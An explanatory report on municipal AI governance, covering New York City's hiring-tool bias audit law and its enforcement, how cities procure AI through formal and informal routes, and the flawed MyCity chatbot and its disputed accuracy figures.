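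If a hiring tool advances 50 of 100 male applicants and 40 of 100 female applicants, the selection rates are 0.50 and 0.40, and the women's impact ratio is 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.80. This just meets the four-fifths rule, a guideline under which US federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact. The ratio alone does not establish whether an employer has discriminated.

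If another 40 applicants do not state their sex and 10 of them advance, the auditor must report the 40 but leaves them out of the ratio, and does not have to report that 10 advanced.

| Assumption about the 40 people | Women's selection rate | Men's selection rate | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in a published audit | 40/100 = 0.40 | 50/100 = 0.50 | 0.80 |
| All women, 10 advanced | 50/140 = 0.36 | 50/100 = 0.50 | 0.71 |
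| All men, 10 advanced | 40/100 = 0.40 | 60/140 = 0.43 | 0.93 |
| All women, none advanced | 40/140 = 0.29 | 50/100 = 0.50 | 0.57 |

If all 40 were women, the ratio falls to 0.71, below the four-fifths threshold. A reader who does not know that 10 of them advanced also has to consider the last row. These are extreme cases, because people who leave a question blank are rarely all of one sex. But the published figure of 0.80 does not show the uncertainty.

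Using the median causes a different problem for tools that only give scores. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the impact ratio is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 15 of them are men, the women's selection rate is a third of the men's. A correct audit can miss this difference because it compares rates at the median, and few employers set their cut-off there.

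The law also sets no maximum disparity. According to the FAQ that DCWP published with its rules, an employer does not have to take any specific action after a bad result, although it must still obey discrimination law. The rules illustrate the calculation with an invented score for "culture fit", on which white applicants have an impact ratio of 0.58. An employer could post that figure and keep using the tool without violating Local Law 144.

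A fixed minimum would also have drawbacks, because ratios for small groups are unstable. In another of the city's invented examples, a tool selects seven of 17 Native American women, which gives a ratio of 0.79. Selecting one more would raise the ratio to 0.90. For this reason the rules let auditors omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as long as they explain why and publish the group's size and selection rate.

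### A search of 391 employers' websites

In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University tried to find audits and notices as a job seeker might. Wright and colleagues gave them a random sample of 391 employers, drawn mainly from those that had recently hired Cornell graduates. After an hour of training, the students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its pages on LinkedIn and Indeed. The researchers then checked the documents and invited the employers to correct any errors.

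The team found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice. Only 11 employers in the whole sample had posted both.

The researchers rejected the conclusion that about 95% of the employers were breaking the law. An employer with no visible audit might not use an AEDT, might have decided that its tool carried too little weight to count, or might have sent its notices by email. It might also never have heard of the law, still be looking for an auditor, have hidden the results, or have posted them where the students did not look. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for this uncertainty, in which the public cannot tell whether an employer is obeying the law or breaking it.

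Employers' replies suggest that many had decided the law did not apply to them. Of the 26 that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said so. Two others supplied audits that the search had missed, and one said it used AEDTs elsewhere but had chosen not to for jobs in New York City. One employer whose website the students searched had posted an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that its tool was not an AEDT. Employers may well be right about their own tools, but neither the students nor the researchers could check.

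The sample leans towards professional jobs, so the results may not hold for shops or warehouses. The students did not apply for any jobs, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants. Even experienced searchers missed audits. *NYC AI Audit Law* (Fleischer-Black, 2023) lists only five companies' results, found in September 2023 with help from lawyers and auditors, although the researchers had found 14 employers' audits within a month of the law taking effect.

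Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.80, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule. Either the tools treated groups roughly equally, or employers with bad results kept them private. Auditors interviewed for a companion study supported the second explanation, saying that many tools on the market fail the rule and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down an audit that showed low ratios for two groups, and did not reply when the researchers wrote to it.

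Employers have a reason to hide low ratios. A rejected applicant could use a published low ratio as evidence in court, and a discrimination suit can cost far more than the city's fines. A lawyer might therefore advise a client that violating Local Law 144 is the smaller risk. This incentive makes the published ratios a poor guide to the tools in use, though it does not prove that employers are withholding bad audits.

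### What 116 published audits contain

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, tried to collect every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They searched employers' careers pages and privacy policies, ran keyword searches, and compared their list with other researchers' lists. When they found an audit on an auditor's website, they searched there for more. Six people spent hundreds of hours on this work and found 116 audits in 44 reports. Two of the six work for the American Civil Liberties Union, a campaign group, but the team published its data and code so that others can check the results.

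Employers often replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, so the researchers saved permanent copies. One report disappeared before they had preserved it properly. They found 2024 follow-ups to only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. As with the Cornell study, a missing second audit could mean that an employer had broken the law or stopped using the tool.

At least one ratio was below 0.80 in 53% of the audits, a worse result than in the earlier study. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because this one counts audits and the earlier one counts ratios. In the earlier study, nine of 386 ratios (2.3%) were low. If low ratios occurred at random at that rate, about 42% of audits with all 23 ratios would still have at least one. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or ethnicity, alone or combined with sex, and none came from comparisons by sex alone.

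Missing data made even these figures doubtful. In 83% of the audits, the auditor lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and in several, the people with missing data far outnumbered the rest. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how low each ratio could be, much as in the last row of the table above, and found that 70% of ratios could fall below 0.80. If the people with missing data had the same mix of groups as everyone else, 28% could. The 70% figure is a worst case rather than an estimate, but the gap between the two figures shows how much the ratios depend on applicants whose race or sex is unknown.

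Sixteen percent of the reports relied on test data instead of data from real applicants. The rules allow this if an employer has too few records for a statistically significant result. In one case, the auditor produced the scores with a random number generator. Random scores put about half of every group above the median, so the ratios come out near 1.00 however biased the real tool may be. Another audit used test data in which every group had the same selection rate.

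Real data can also be uninformative about a particular employer. The rules let companies pool their records if they use the same tool, and the reports that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted on tools from the vendor HireVue appeared to share some results. This may be lawful, but an applicant to JetBlue cannot tell from such a report how JetBlue's own applicants fared.

Some of the omissions look like violations. Employers must publish the date they began using a tool, but the researchers could not find it for 86% of the audits. Outsiders can spot such omissions only when an employer publishes something, so the law exposes employers that try to comply more than those that ignore it and post nothing.

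The researchers made ten recommendations for future audit laws. Several concern access to audits: a central public collection, a standard format that computers can read, and a ban on deleting old reports. Others would make the tests more demanding by covering traits such as age and disability, giving auditors more access to the system, calculating how much missing data could change the result, and measuring disparities at the cut-offs employers actually use. They also want clear criteria for an auditor's overall verdict and disclosure of who reviewed the results. They recommend that employers register an audit before using a tool and that the regulator visibly penalise those that don't. Registration would matter most for enforcement because DCWP could then look for missing audits without searching thousands of websites.

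### How the city handled complaints

DCWP mostly waited for people to complain. In June 2025, its then commissioner told the city council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law from the administration in office when it passed (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). She said the department had held roundtables and informed business groups, would continue with an "education-first approach", and had not received a significant number of complaints.

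A December 2025 report by the state comptroller, whose office also audits how city agencies govern their own AI, helps to explain why. It covered the law's first two years of enforcement. Auditors called 311, the city's helpline, posing as people with complaints about hiring tools, and 75% of their calls never reached DCWP, according to DLA Piper. DCI Consulting reported that one caller was told to complain to the employer accused of the violation. The city did not record most of the calls as complaints about AEDTs, and its website gave no specific instructions for filing such complaints.

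A low number of complaints is therefore weak evidence that employers comply. As in the invented county, few applicants know that a score affected them, and to complain in New York they would also need to know that the employer gave the score enough weight for the law to apply. An employer that breaks the law by sending no notice also keeps applicants from finding out that a score was used.

DCWP had checked one group of employers, 32 companies from lists by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union, without waiting for complaints. It reviewed their published audits and found one problem. The comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the people who did them, the data and methods, and public posting. DCWP's staff had not used the department's enforcement workbook or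 consulted the city's technology office, which has the expertise that Mayuga said DCWP lacked.

Some of the 17 potential violations might turn out to be lawful. But all 32 companies reviewed had published an audit, so the review left out employers that had not, which are likely to have the worst violations.

DCWP accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. DCI Consulting described the department's response in detail. The firm sells bias audits and produced about a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected.

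| Problem | DCWP's response |
|---|---|
| Complaints get lost | Will clarify instructions, train staff and track complaints from receipt to enforcement |
| Reviews of audits are superficial | Will consult the technology office, interview employers, watch demonstrations and read system documents |
| Nobody monitors the yearly deadline | Will monitor it |
| Few people complain | Declined to research why |
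| Some violations never lead to a complaint | Declined to create a process for finding them |
| Auditors found potential violations | Declined to investigate them all, but may review some |

DCWP argued that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources justified relying on complaints. The first argument is weak, because DCWP had barely looked for such evidence. The second is more reasonable, since a consumer agency has many laws to enforce and hidden fees probably affect more people than hiring software. But DCWP refused the recommendations that would have dealt with employers who post nothing. Better handling of complaints will not reach those employers if applicants don't know there is anything to complain about.

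Null compliance also does not have to limit DCWP as much as it limits researchers. Wright and colleagues wrote that Local Law 144 gives the department no power to investigate proactively. The comptroller's auditors, however, concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement, and WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) notes that DCWP's commissioner has a general power to issue subpoenas. The department could apparently ask an employer which tools it uses and how much weight it gives each score, which researchers cannot learn from the employer's website.

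### Enforcement in 2026

Sam Levine became commissioner in January 2026, after leading consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer regulator. His first priorities were hidden fees and subscriptions that are hard to cancel, according to Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026). Mayor Zohran Mamdani has since given the department more money, more staff, and a new research and analytics division.

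Under other laws, the new division helped recover $131.5 million from DoorDash for food delivery workers, and it plans to use data analysis to enforce wage rules, according to Law360's *NYC Data Chief On $131M DoorDash Wage Deal, New Division*. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported that Levine, in a speech around the beginning of October, set out an AI strategy that emphasised enforcing existing laws. Local Law 144 is an obvious candidate for such enforcement.

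In November, WilmerHale advised companies to list their AEDTs in case DCWP investigated them. Law firms have a commercial interest in such warnings, but this one shows that lawyers who advise companies take the department more seriously than before. It is still unclear whether DCWP has fined anyone under Local Law 144. Its refusal to look for violations dates from the previous administration, and a commissioner who favours enforcement could reverse it without a new law.

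### An audit market that employers can leave

The law's defenders can point to the market it created for auditing hiring software, with 11 auditors in Gerchick and colleagues' collection. They can also point to the public figures it produced on how different groups fare with particular tools, which researchers have since turned into a dataset. Both research teams needed those figures to discover how much the audits leave out.

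The law may also have made employers more careful. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some employers had stopped using the tools even though nobody was enforcing the law. Wright and colleagues think the law is most likely to bring change this way, by making companies measure what their software does and ask whether they need it. However, dropping a tool does not necessarily reduce discrimination, because recruiters can be biased too and the law does not require anyone to audit them.

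The main objection is that employers can avoid the law while keeping their tools, by giving the score slightly less weight or by describing its role differently. Actually relying less on the score is arguably what the council wanted, but changing only the description exempts an employer without changing how it treats applicants. Outsiders can't see either change, and the published audits come from employers that chose to accept the law's burdens, so nobody can use the audits to show whether bias in hiring is falling.

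Wright and colleagues would close this loophole by covering any system that produces a score or ranking of applicants, however the employer uses it. Both companies in the example would then need an audit. But employers would no longer have a legal reason to rely less on scores. The wider definition would also cover tools that barely affect decisions, and their owners would have to pay for audits of little value.

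A less costly change would require large employers to declare each year whether they use software to score applicants and, if they think the law does not apply, to explain why. Under the current law, an employer that considers itself exempt does not have to tell anyone. City agencies already must report on their own algorithms, even when they have none to list. Employers could still make false declarations, but DCWP could check a sample, and an applicant or former employee could challenge one.

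### Why the city can hardly reach vendors

Most employers rent hiring software from vendors, which train the models and often hold the data. Local Law 144 makes the employer alone responsible for getting an audit, and the City of New York's FAQ states that the vendor is not responsible. Wright and colleagues explain that a city can regulate employers within its borders but not software companies based elsewhere. The employer therefore has to answer for a system it may not understand and can't retrain. If the ratios are bad, it can change its cut-off, complain to the vendor or stop using the tool. Auditors have also had trouble getting the data they need.

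This is partly the council's choice. DCWP enforces consumer and labour laws against companies based elsewhere that do business in New York City, as it did in the DoorDash case. The council could try to apply a similar rule to vendors that supply hiring tools to local employers, though they might challenge it in court.

The duty on employers puts some indirect pressure on vendors. An employer that needs an audit has a reason to prefer a product that comes with one, and several vendors have commissioned and posted audits although the law does not require them to. Vendors can use these audits in their marketing, and some exaggerate what the audits show. Gerchick and colleagues found that one vendor claimed its audit had ensured that its screening features were "not influenced by any biases" but did not publish how many applicants there were in each group.

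The law also doesn't require an audit for jobs based outside the city, according to a presentation that DCWP gave to auditors. When a remote worker's employer has offices both inside and outside the city, the presentation says that whether an audit is required depends on the facts. A national company can therefore stop using a tool for its New York City jobs and keep using it everywhere else, as one employer told the Cornell researchers it had done. A state law such as Illinois's covers more employers, but companies can still treat applicants differently from state to state.

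The city has more influence over vendors when it is the customer. An agency buying a tool to rank its job applicants can refuse to sign unless the vendor, wherever it is based, provides selection rates and lets an auditor test the tool.

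## Interviews and surveys: how officials buy AI

A city has the most influence over a vendor before it signs a contract, but its employees can also get AI through alternative purchasing routes, often without a new contract. Johnson and colleagues documented these routes through interviews in seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024. Surveys from 2025 and 2026 suggest that local governments have adopted AI faster than they have written rules for it, although most of the samples were small or self-selected.

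### An ordinary purchase, step by step

The same purchasing rules apply to AI as to pencils and school buses. A department identifies a need and, if the purchase is large enough, the city publishes a request for proposals (RFP) describing what it wants. Vendors submit written proposals, and a committee scores them. One procurement specialist showed the interviewers how this had worked for an earlier IT purchase. Ten employees gave each vendor between 1 and 15 points on criteria such as the project plan and the team's qualifications, then met to choose three vendors for live demonstrations.

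The city and the winning vendor then agree on a contract, often starting from one side's standard template. The contract sets the price and length, and may also settle who pays if a resident sues over bias. One city that was struggling to reach its vendor found that the contract allowed it no more than five support calls. In some cities the council must approve the contract at a public meeting. When the contract ends, the city renews it or looks for another product.

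A city could add an AI check at every step of a purchase. Some local governments have begun adding checks to the request for proposals, the scoring of proposals and the contract, according to Pitt Cyber, a University of Pittsburgh institute whose staff worked on the study.

| Step | Who acts | AI check that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| Need | Department | Ask who could be harmed and whether the task needs AI at all |
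| Request for proposals | Department, purchasing office | Require vendors to describe training data, tests and error rates |
| Scoring | Evaluation committee | Give points for the likely effect on residents; let an AI reviewer reject a bid |
| Contract | Lawyers, vendor | Secure the right to test and to hear about new AI features |
| Approval | Council or senior official | Publish the risk assessment before the vote |
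| Renewal | Department, purchasing office | Compare results with the vendor's promises; review features added since |

Checks before the contract are limited because cities usually had to sign before they could use a paywalled system, so reviewers judged documents and a sales demonstration rather than how the system handled the city's own cases. After a system had caused harm, several employees regretted the terms they had negotiated, but cities often did not renegotiate. Contract renewal may therefore be a city's first chance to negotiate using evidence from its own use of the system.

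### What 19 employees described

Johnson and colleagues began with contacts in four cities, who led them to people in three more. They invited eight cities, and seven agreed. Many cities required employees to get permission to take part, so the researchers recruited city by city and asked their first contacts to introduce colleagues. The semi-structured interviews lasted 60 to 90 minutes and covered set topics, but people could dwell on what they knew best. Each employee described an AI purchase and then its difficulties.

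The recordings came to 23 hours. Two researchers labelled each transcript and settled their disagreements, and the team grouped the resulting 305 labels into themes. It also compared what people said with purchasing handbooks, AI policies and contract templates where it could get them.

The cities differed most in who had to know about a purchase. In one, every employee had to open a ticket with the IT department before buying software. In another, departments such as the police and schools could buy technology without consulting IT. Where IT staff did review a product, they mostly checked its security, its ease of use and whether it worked with existing systems. Those checks suit software that follows fixed rules, but they do not establish whether a model trained on other people's data makes good predictions about local residents. Cities that already had privacy programmes or surveillance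 ordinances tended to ask more, for instance about where training data came from and whether people had consented to its use.

Three cities had set up a separate AI review. An employee who wanted a tool filled in a form or opened a ticket, and trained reviewers assessed the risk. Some cities then required monitoring or public reporting for high-risk systems. One reviewer promised colleagues next-day approval for low-risk systems. Such a review can cover free tools, which a purchasing office may never see. But some reviewers could only advise, and purchases went ahead even when vendors had not met the city's standards.

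The researchers identified three main challenges. One was that officials knew much less than the vendors selling to them. A team buying a chatbot never discussed the risk of wrong answers with the vendor. Other officials knew what to ask but could not interpret the reply. A privacy manager wondered how her department was supposed to know whether a reported accuracy figure was good. Vendors also tested their products on their own data, so officials could not compare the products.

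Cities also lacked leverage over vendors. Vendors withheld accuracy figures, refused to say whether they would train their models on city data, and refused to let cities opt out of new AI features. Some vendors were more helpful. One was open about the limitations of its autonomous drones, and the city wrote its rules to keep the drones out of places where they were inaccurate.

The remaining challenge was deciding who should check a system after the purchase. Four interviewees described evaluating models themselves, while seven thought that monitoring and audits were the vendor's job. Vendors know their products better, but they have little reason to report bad results. Johnson and colleagues concluded that government employees should do most of this work, although many employees doubted they had the time or skill.

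These findings are good evidence of how purchases can go wrong, but not of how often they do. Ten of the 19 people in the study worked in cities of more than 500,000 residents, and only three in cities of under 200,000. Even a city of 150,000 is unusually large. In Pennsylvania, nearly 90% of the 2,555 municipalities have fewer than 10,000 residents (Silva, Schwanke and Ruff, 2026, *AI Reached Local Governments Before Policy Did*). Sixteen of the 19 worked in IT or innovation departments and none in a police or welfare department, so the study has little on how the staff who use these tools acquire them.

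The sample may also understate some problems and overstate others. Cities willing to talk to researchers about AI probably pay more attention to it than most. But a city that never asks vendors for error rates has no refusals to report, so vendors may seem less cooperative in the cities that ask most. Even well-placed officials did not always know the facts. One said that, as far as they knew, their city had never bought anything related to AI, but colleagues there said it had.

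### Routes that avoid the usual checks

In 2018 the public learned that the New Orleans police had been using predictive software from the data company Palantir to decide where to send officers. Because Palantir had donated the software, the city's rules did not require a council debate or vote, and council members did not know about the arrangement (Johnson, Silva and Heidari, 2025, *Want Accountable AI in Government?*). Other ways of acquiring AI avoid different checks.

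| Route | Check it avoids |
|---|---|
| Small purchase below a price threshold | Competitive bidding and the committee's scoring |
| Purchasing card | Often the purchasing office and contract negotiation too, because the employee accepts the vendor's online terms |
| Another government's contract, known as piggybacking | The city's own bidding, and often any negotiation over AI terms |
| Donation | Approval rules that apply only when the city pays |
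| University partnership | The same rules, if the university supplies the tool as research |
| Free tool | All purchasing checks, and IT review unless the city requires it for free software |
| New feature in an existing product | Everything the city checked before it signed the original contract |

Cities can close some of these routes. One interviewee's city sent even donations through central purchasing review, because they still came with a contract and a description of the work.

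Price thresholds let a small purchasing office concentrate on the contracts where the city could lose the most money, but price is a poor guide to the risk of an AI tool. An employee in one city used a free transcription service that lacked proper consent for collecting data, and an IT director worried that it could expose residents' information or confidential city business.

A city can also end up using AI through a contract for something else. Planning Magazine's *The Powerful Tool Behind Your AI Buying Decisions* gives the example of a public works department that hires a planning firm to help decide which streets to repair. The firm brings in another company, which grades every street with AI. If the grades put the wealthiest neighbourhoods first, neither the department nor the planning firm can explain why. The city may have followed every purchasing rule, but nobody asked about an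 AI model because the contract was for advice.

Johnson and colleagues inferred from interviews that cities acquire most AI without a formal bidding process. They did not count purchases, but the conclusion is plausible because a free chatbot takes minutes to adopt and a request for proposals can take months. Even a count would give a writing assistant the same weight as a system that ranks benefit claims.

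### How a fraud score arrives without a review

Suppose the invented county bought its housing-benefit software in 2022. It published a request for proposals, five employees scored the bids, and the county board approved a five-year contract at $60,000 a year. The product stored applications and printed letters, so nobody asked about AI. In 2025 the vendor adds the fraud score in a routine update at no extra charge.

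After the update, investigators begin to delay payments because of a score that no county employee has examined, even though everyone follows the rules. The department did not ask for the score, so it files no purchase request. The price stays the same, so the update does not cross a spending threshold, and there are no new bids to evaluate. The contract allows the vendor to improve its product, and the county's lawyers read only new contracts and amendments. The board will not vote on the software again until 2027. The IT department reviews requests for new programs, but the six caseworkers already have this one on their computers.

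Real vendors add features in the same way, though usually less consequential ones. Six of the employees Johnson and colleagues interviewed described trouble switching off AI in software their cities depended on. One city stopped paying for Zoom over discomfort with its AI notetaker. Dropping a system that holds every open benefits case would be much harder.

StateTech's *State and Local Security Leaders Share How They Handle Vendor AI Use* (2026) covered a conference where Maine's chief information security officer said he asks vendors for a way to turn AI off, but they want to advertise it. Georgia's chief information officer said her state's contracts require vendors to disclose AI. GovRAMP, which vets the security of cloud products for state and local governments, notifies participating agencies when generative AI gains access to a product's data. Such a notice would help with a chatbot,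 but the county's fraud score is predictive, not generative, so it might not trigger one.

### Nearly 30 pilots in San Antonio

San Antonio tested AI products before committing to them. Emily Royall led the city's team for evaluating new technology for seven years and ran nearly 30 pilots, including AI cameras, chatbots for residents and generative tools for purchasing staff. In *Cities Need a New Model for Incentivizing Responsible AI* (2025), she writes that many systems were not designed for city conditions. Some of the image and data classifiers had been trained on examples from closed campuses in distant Midwestern cities, so they often failed in the field. Some products also had insecure connections to other software or could not explain their results.

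A pilot can reveal such faults because the city tests the product on its own streets and residents before making a long commitment. A scoring committee that reads about good results on a Midwestern campus cannot discover that the product will do worse in Texas.

However, testing gave San Antonio little bargaining power. When Royall's team turned its findings into requirements for larger purchases, it found that one city was too small a customer to change what vendors offered. Royall therefore wants cities to set performance standards together and buy jointly.

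Royall's account gives more detail about products than the interviews do, but she does not name the tools or say how many failed. She now works for an organisation that promotes better public purchasing, so she has a professional interest in the remedy she proposes. A public record of each pilot's result would be more useful to other cities. The City of Seattle reported the status of its 16 AI pilots, eight of which had ended with a decision. A list like this, with the reasons for each decision, could help a smaller city avoid repeating a failed test.

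### What surveys show about use, rules and skills

Several surveys cover places that the interviews did not. The Local Government Association's *State of the Sector* (2025) covers English councils. Silva and colleagues, two of whom also worked on research into the seven cities, surveyed small governments in Pennsylvania. Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues surveyed individual public employees in ten countries for *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026). Just over a third of those employees worked in local government.

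| Survey | Who answered | Use of AI | Rules and skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local Government Association, December 2024 to February 2025 | 104 of 317 English councils, a 33% response rate | 95% were using or exploring it | 41% used a specific AI policy to manage risk; 56% said a lack of staff capabilities was a barrier |
| Silva and colleagues, 2026 | 35 people, mostly senior staff of small Pennsylvania governments; self-selected | Two-thirds used generative AI for work at least monthly | Most had no generative AI policy; half named lack of staff expertise as the biggest barrier |
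| Esnaashari and colleagues, March 2025 | 3,362 paid participants from an online panel; no response rate | 74% had used some form of AI at work | More than half said there was not enough guidance |

All three found that AI use was common and that many people lacked the rules or skills for using it. The percentages are less reliable. Only 24% of England's district councils, which are generally the smaller ones, answered the Local Government Association's survey, compared with 47% of metropolitan districts. About 30 of the 104 responses also came unchanged from an earlier survey because those councils had not sent an update. The association's figures are therefore partly out of date and may understate how fast councils were changing.

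American figures on policies are lower. Jordan (2026) reports in *How NLC's AI & Emerging Tech Forum Is Advancing Responsible AI*, written for the National League of Cities, that 9% of local governments have formal AI policies and 10% have assigned staff to AI. These numbers come from earlier surveys, so they are weak evidence about the end of 2026. *Developing and Updating AI Use Policies* (Coates' Canons, September 2026), a post on a University of North Carolina blog for local officials, still described many local governments as having no AI policy or guidelines.

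Estimates of how many employees use AI also vary. In a survey of 2,000 US state and local employees, MissionSquare Research Institute found that 46% used AI at work and 17% used it daily. Esnaashari and colleagues found that 70% of their American participants had used generative AI, but this figure includes employees who had tried it and stopped. They also recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys, and such people may be keener on technology than their colleagues.

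Unapproved use is harder to measure, because employees may not admit to it or may not know what their employer allows. In *Shadow AI in government*, Butler (2026) reports that 27% of government professionals said they used tools their organisation had not approved. More than a quarter of the Pennsylvania officials used personal, free accounts for work. This does not break any policy if the official's township has none, but the risk to residents' data is similar either way.

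In the EU countries that Esnaashari and colleagues covered, 65% of participants had used generative AI, but only 19% said their organisation had adopted AI. This suggests that employees began using AI before their organisations adopted it, though it does not mean that 46% were breaking rules. An organisation may tolerate a tool it has not formally adopted, and a teacher or nurse may not know what head office has bought.

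Asking every department in one city may be more useful than another voluntary survey. Internal auditors in Fort Worth, Texas, surveyed departments and found that 18 of 27 used AI tools or software that included AI (City of Fort Worth, 2026). But departments can report only the AI features they have noticed. Among the English councils that had bought or were buying AI from suppliers, 61% said that understanding how AI was embedded in a product was a considerable barrier.

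*AI Readiness of UK LAs 2025*, a study led by Heriot-Watt University, found that several smaller councils did much better than expected and some well-resourced ones did worse. The study covered 208 councils, according to Eichler (2026) in *Report finds uneven AI readiness across councils*. The Pennsylvania officials mostly wanted basic training and examples from similar governments nearby, and ranked written guidance well below learning from one another. A township with too few employees to run 30 pilots could still ask a neighbouring government whether a product worked.

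### Is procurement the best point of control?

Royall argues in Planning Magazine that purchasing is a powerful tool because a city can enforce a contract, while a policy or guideline does not bind the vendor. One of the interviews, with a city IT leader, supports this. Her city had a council-approved policy that made AI reviews compulsory, and she refused to buy a product when the vendor told her that basic facts about its model's performance were proprietary.

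A purchasing office cannot refuse a tool it never hears about, so if most AI enters through purchasing cards, free accounts and software updates, stricter requests for proposals (RFPs) will not affect most of it. They may also encourage employees to avoid the formal process, which many already find slow. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) found that many vendors treat their answers to standard questions partly as marketing, so those answers are of limited use on their own.

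AI tools that officials use without going through procurement are probably less risky on average. More than 70% of the generative AI users that Esnaashari and colleagues surveyed used it to write emails, and relatively few used it to work directly with the public. A system that scores benefit claims needs access to the city's records, so the city usually needs a contract for it. Risky systems can still bypass procurement, as the New Orleans case shows, and a caseworker can paste a family's file into a free chatbot. But a city with time for only a few thorough reviews would do well to start with its contracts for systems that affect people's benefits, housing or liberty.

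A city can require a review before anyone uses an AI tool, whatever the tool costs. According to *Procuring Public-Sector AI* (Eslami, Heidari and colleagues, 2025), Tempe, Arizona, requires an AI review for every acquisition, and another city makes employees submit a ticket before using any AI system that is not on an approved list. Chapel Hill, North Carolina, sends free AI services through its normal software approval. Fresno, California, has a list of about two dozen programs that employees may use, although the city could not readily say what it had spent on AI, Fresnoland (2026) reported. These rules depend on employees asking first. One city described by Eslami and colleagues surveyed staff anonymously about the AI they already used, so that they could answer without fear of punishment.

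Requiring employees to get approval for new AI tools does not cover features added through updates, because the employee has not chosen a new tool. Only the vendor is certain to know that a feature is coming. The city's contract therefore needs to require the vendor to give notice, cover predictive as well as generative AI, and let the city keep the feature off until someone has reviewed it. This makes procurement important even for AI that arrives years after the purchase. The invented county's next good chance to demand such a clause is the 2027 renewal, and by then its caseworkers may already rely on the score.

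## Case reports: municipal AI systems that failed or were stopped

New York City signed more than 120 agreements for its MyCity website, which gave officials many chances to set conditions for vendors. The site's chatbot still told business owners that illegal practices were allowed. Rotterdam, Amsterdam and New Orleans also had rules or reviews meant to prevent problems with their systems. New York, Rotterdam and Amsterdam eventually stopped using theirs. In New Orleans, police officers were still sending photos to a private facial recognition network seven months after their chief had paused its live alerts. No published account of the four cases credits an algorithm register, a regulator or a resident's formal complaint with exposing the problem.

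### MyCity: missing plans and a chatbot that got the law wrong

In January 2022, New York's mayor, Eric Adams, announced a website where residents could apply for any city service or benefit. The city's technology office wanted to build it in-house but said it had too few staff, so it hired about 50 vendors. By October 2025 it had spent more than $100 million on the project, according to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025). Very little of that paid for AI. The foundations of the website's chatbot, which the city launched in September 2023, cost nearly $600,000, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026).

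City project managers had to approve what each vendor delivered, a citywide policy set maximum loading times for public websites, and staff reviewed the chatbot's answers every week. The technology office ran all these checks on its own project. The city comptroller, an elected official who can audit any city agency, provided an outside check, but only after the city had spent most of the money.

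The auditors' most serious finding about management concerned a planning contractor, Innovative Business Concepts. The city paid it $2.5 million under four contracts that called for a roadmap, detailed project plans and cost estimates. The auditors asked for these documents for months but received only general outlines and some quarterly roadmaps from 2025. They concluded that the office had not held the company to its contracts. The city could not show what it had paid for, although the company may have delivered the missing documents.

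The technology office disagreed with all seven of the auditors' recommendations. In its reply, which the New York City Comptroller (2025) published with the audit, the office said it had hired the company in mid-2022 only to provide a starting point. Other consultants later wrote more specific plans for each part of the site. The office accused the auditors of judging a project built in short, adjustable stages as if it should have been planned in full at the start. But the company's contract combined staged work with upfront planning, partly to keep the work easy to track, and the auditors found no sign that the city had formally removed the missing documents from the contract.

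The reply also listed results that the auditors had given little weight. About 81% of applications for childcare benefits now come through MyCity, which suggests that families find the site usable. The number of children with low-income vouchers also rose from about 7,000 to more than 71,000, but this is weaker evidence because New York State widened eligibility in those years.

The auditors and city officials also disagreed about whether the website should warn applicants about age and income limits. The city found 46% of the 140,760 childcare applications ineligible, and the auditors thought a simple warning would have saved many families the trouble of applying. City officials answered that state rules allow exceptions, for instance for homeless families, so a warning could put off people who qualify.

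In early 2024, reporters from two nonprofit newsrooms, The Markup and THE CITY, questioned the chatbot and found errors in its responses. According to its answers, landlords could turn away tenants with federal housing vouchers, employers could take a cut of workers' tips and shops could refuse cash. All of this is illegal in New York City. The chatbot also failed to give the correct minimum wage.

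Officials had known of the danger. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) reports that the city's small business commissioner, Kevin Kim, mentioned an Air Canada chatbot that had misinformed a customer about refunds. "That can't happen to government", he said in a recorded panel discussion. A co-founder of Nuvalence, which worked on the tool with Kim's office, recalled that the commissioner's team always asked how to "get to yes". The city kept the chatbot online, added disclaimers and improved some answers. In March 2025 it extended the chatbot from business questions to city services in general.

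The comptroller's auditors found in 2025 that small changes in wording could still determine whether the chatbot answered a question. It gave no useful reply to a question about a summer camp for a "kid 5 year old" but a detailed one when the auditors wrote "5 year old kid". Writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" also made a difference. The auditors said this could particularly affect people with learning disabilities or limited English.

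### How one chatbot could be 95% and 85% accurate

The city and the auditors used the same records from the summer of 2025 but divided by different totals.

| Measure | City's calculation | Auditors' calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Accurate answers ÷ prompts recorded = over 95% | Accurate answers ÷ questions asked = 84.8% to 92.7% in August |
| Negative feedback | Negative ratings ÷ all responses = about 2.25% | Negative ratings ÷ all ratings = 71.4% in July and August |

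Suppose users ask 1,000 questions in a week, the system records 900 of them, and staff judge 864 of the answers accurate. The city's method gives 864 ÷ 900, or 96%. The auditors' method gives 864 ÷ 1,000, or 86.4%. If the city's rate for August was between 95% and 99%, as it said, between about 2% and 14% of questions were missing from its total.

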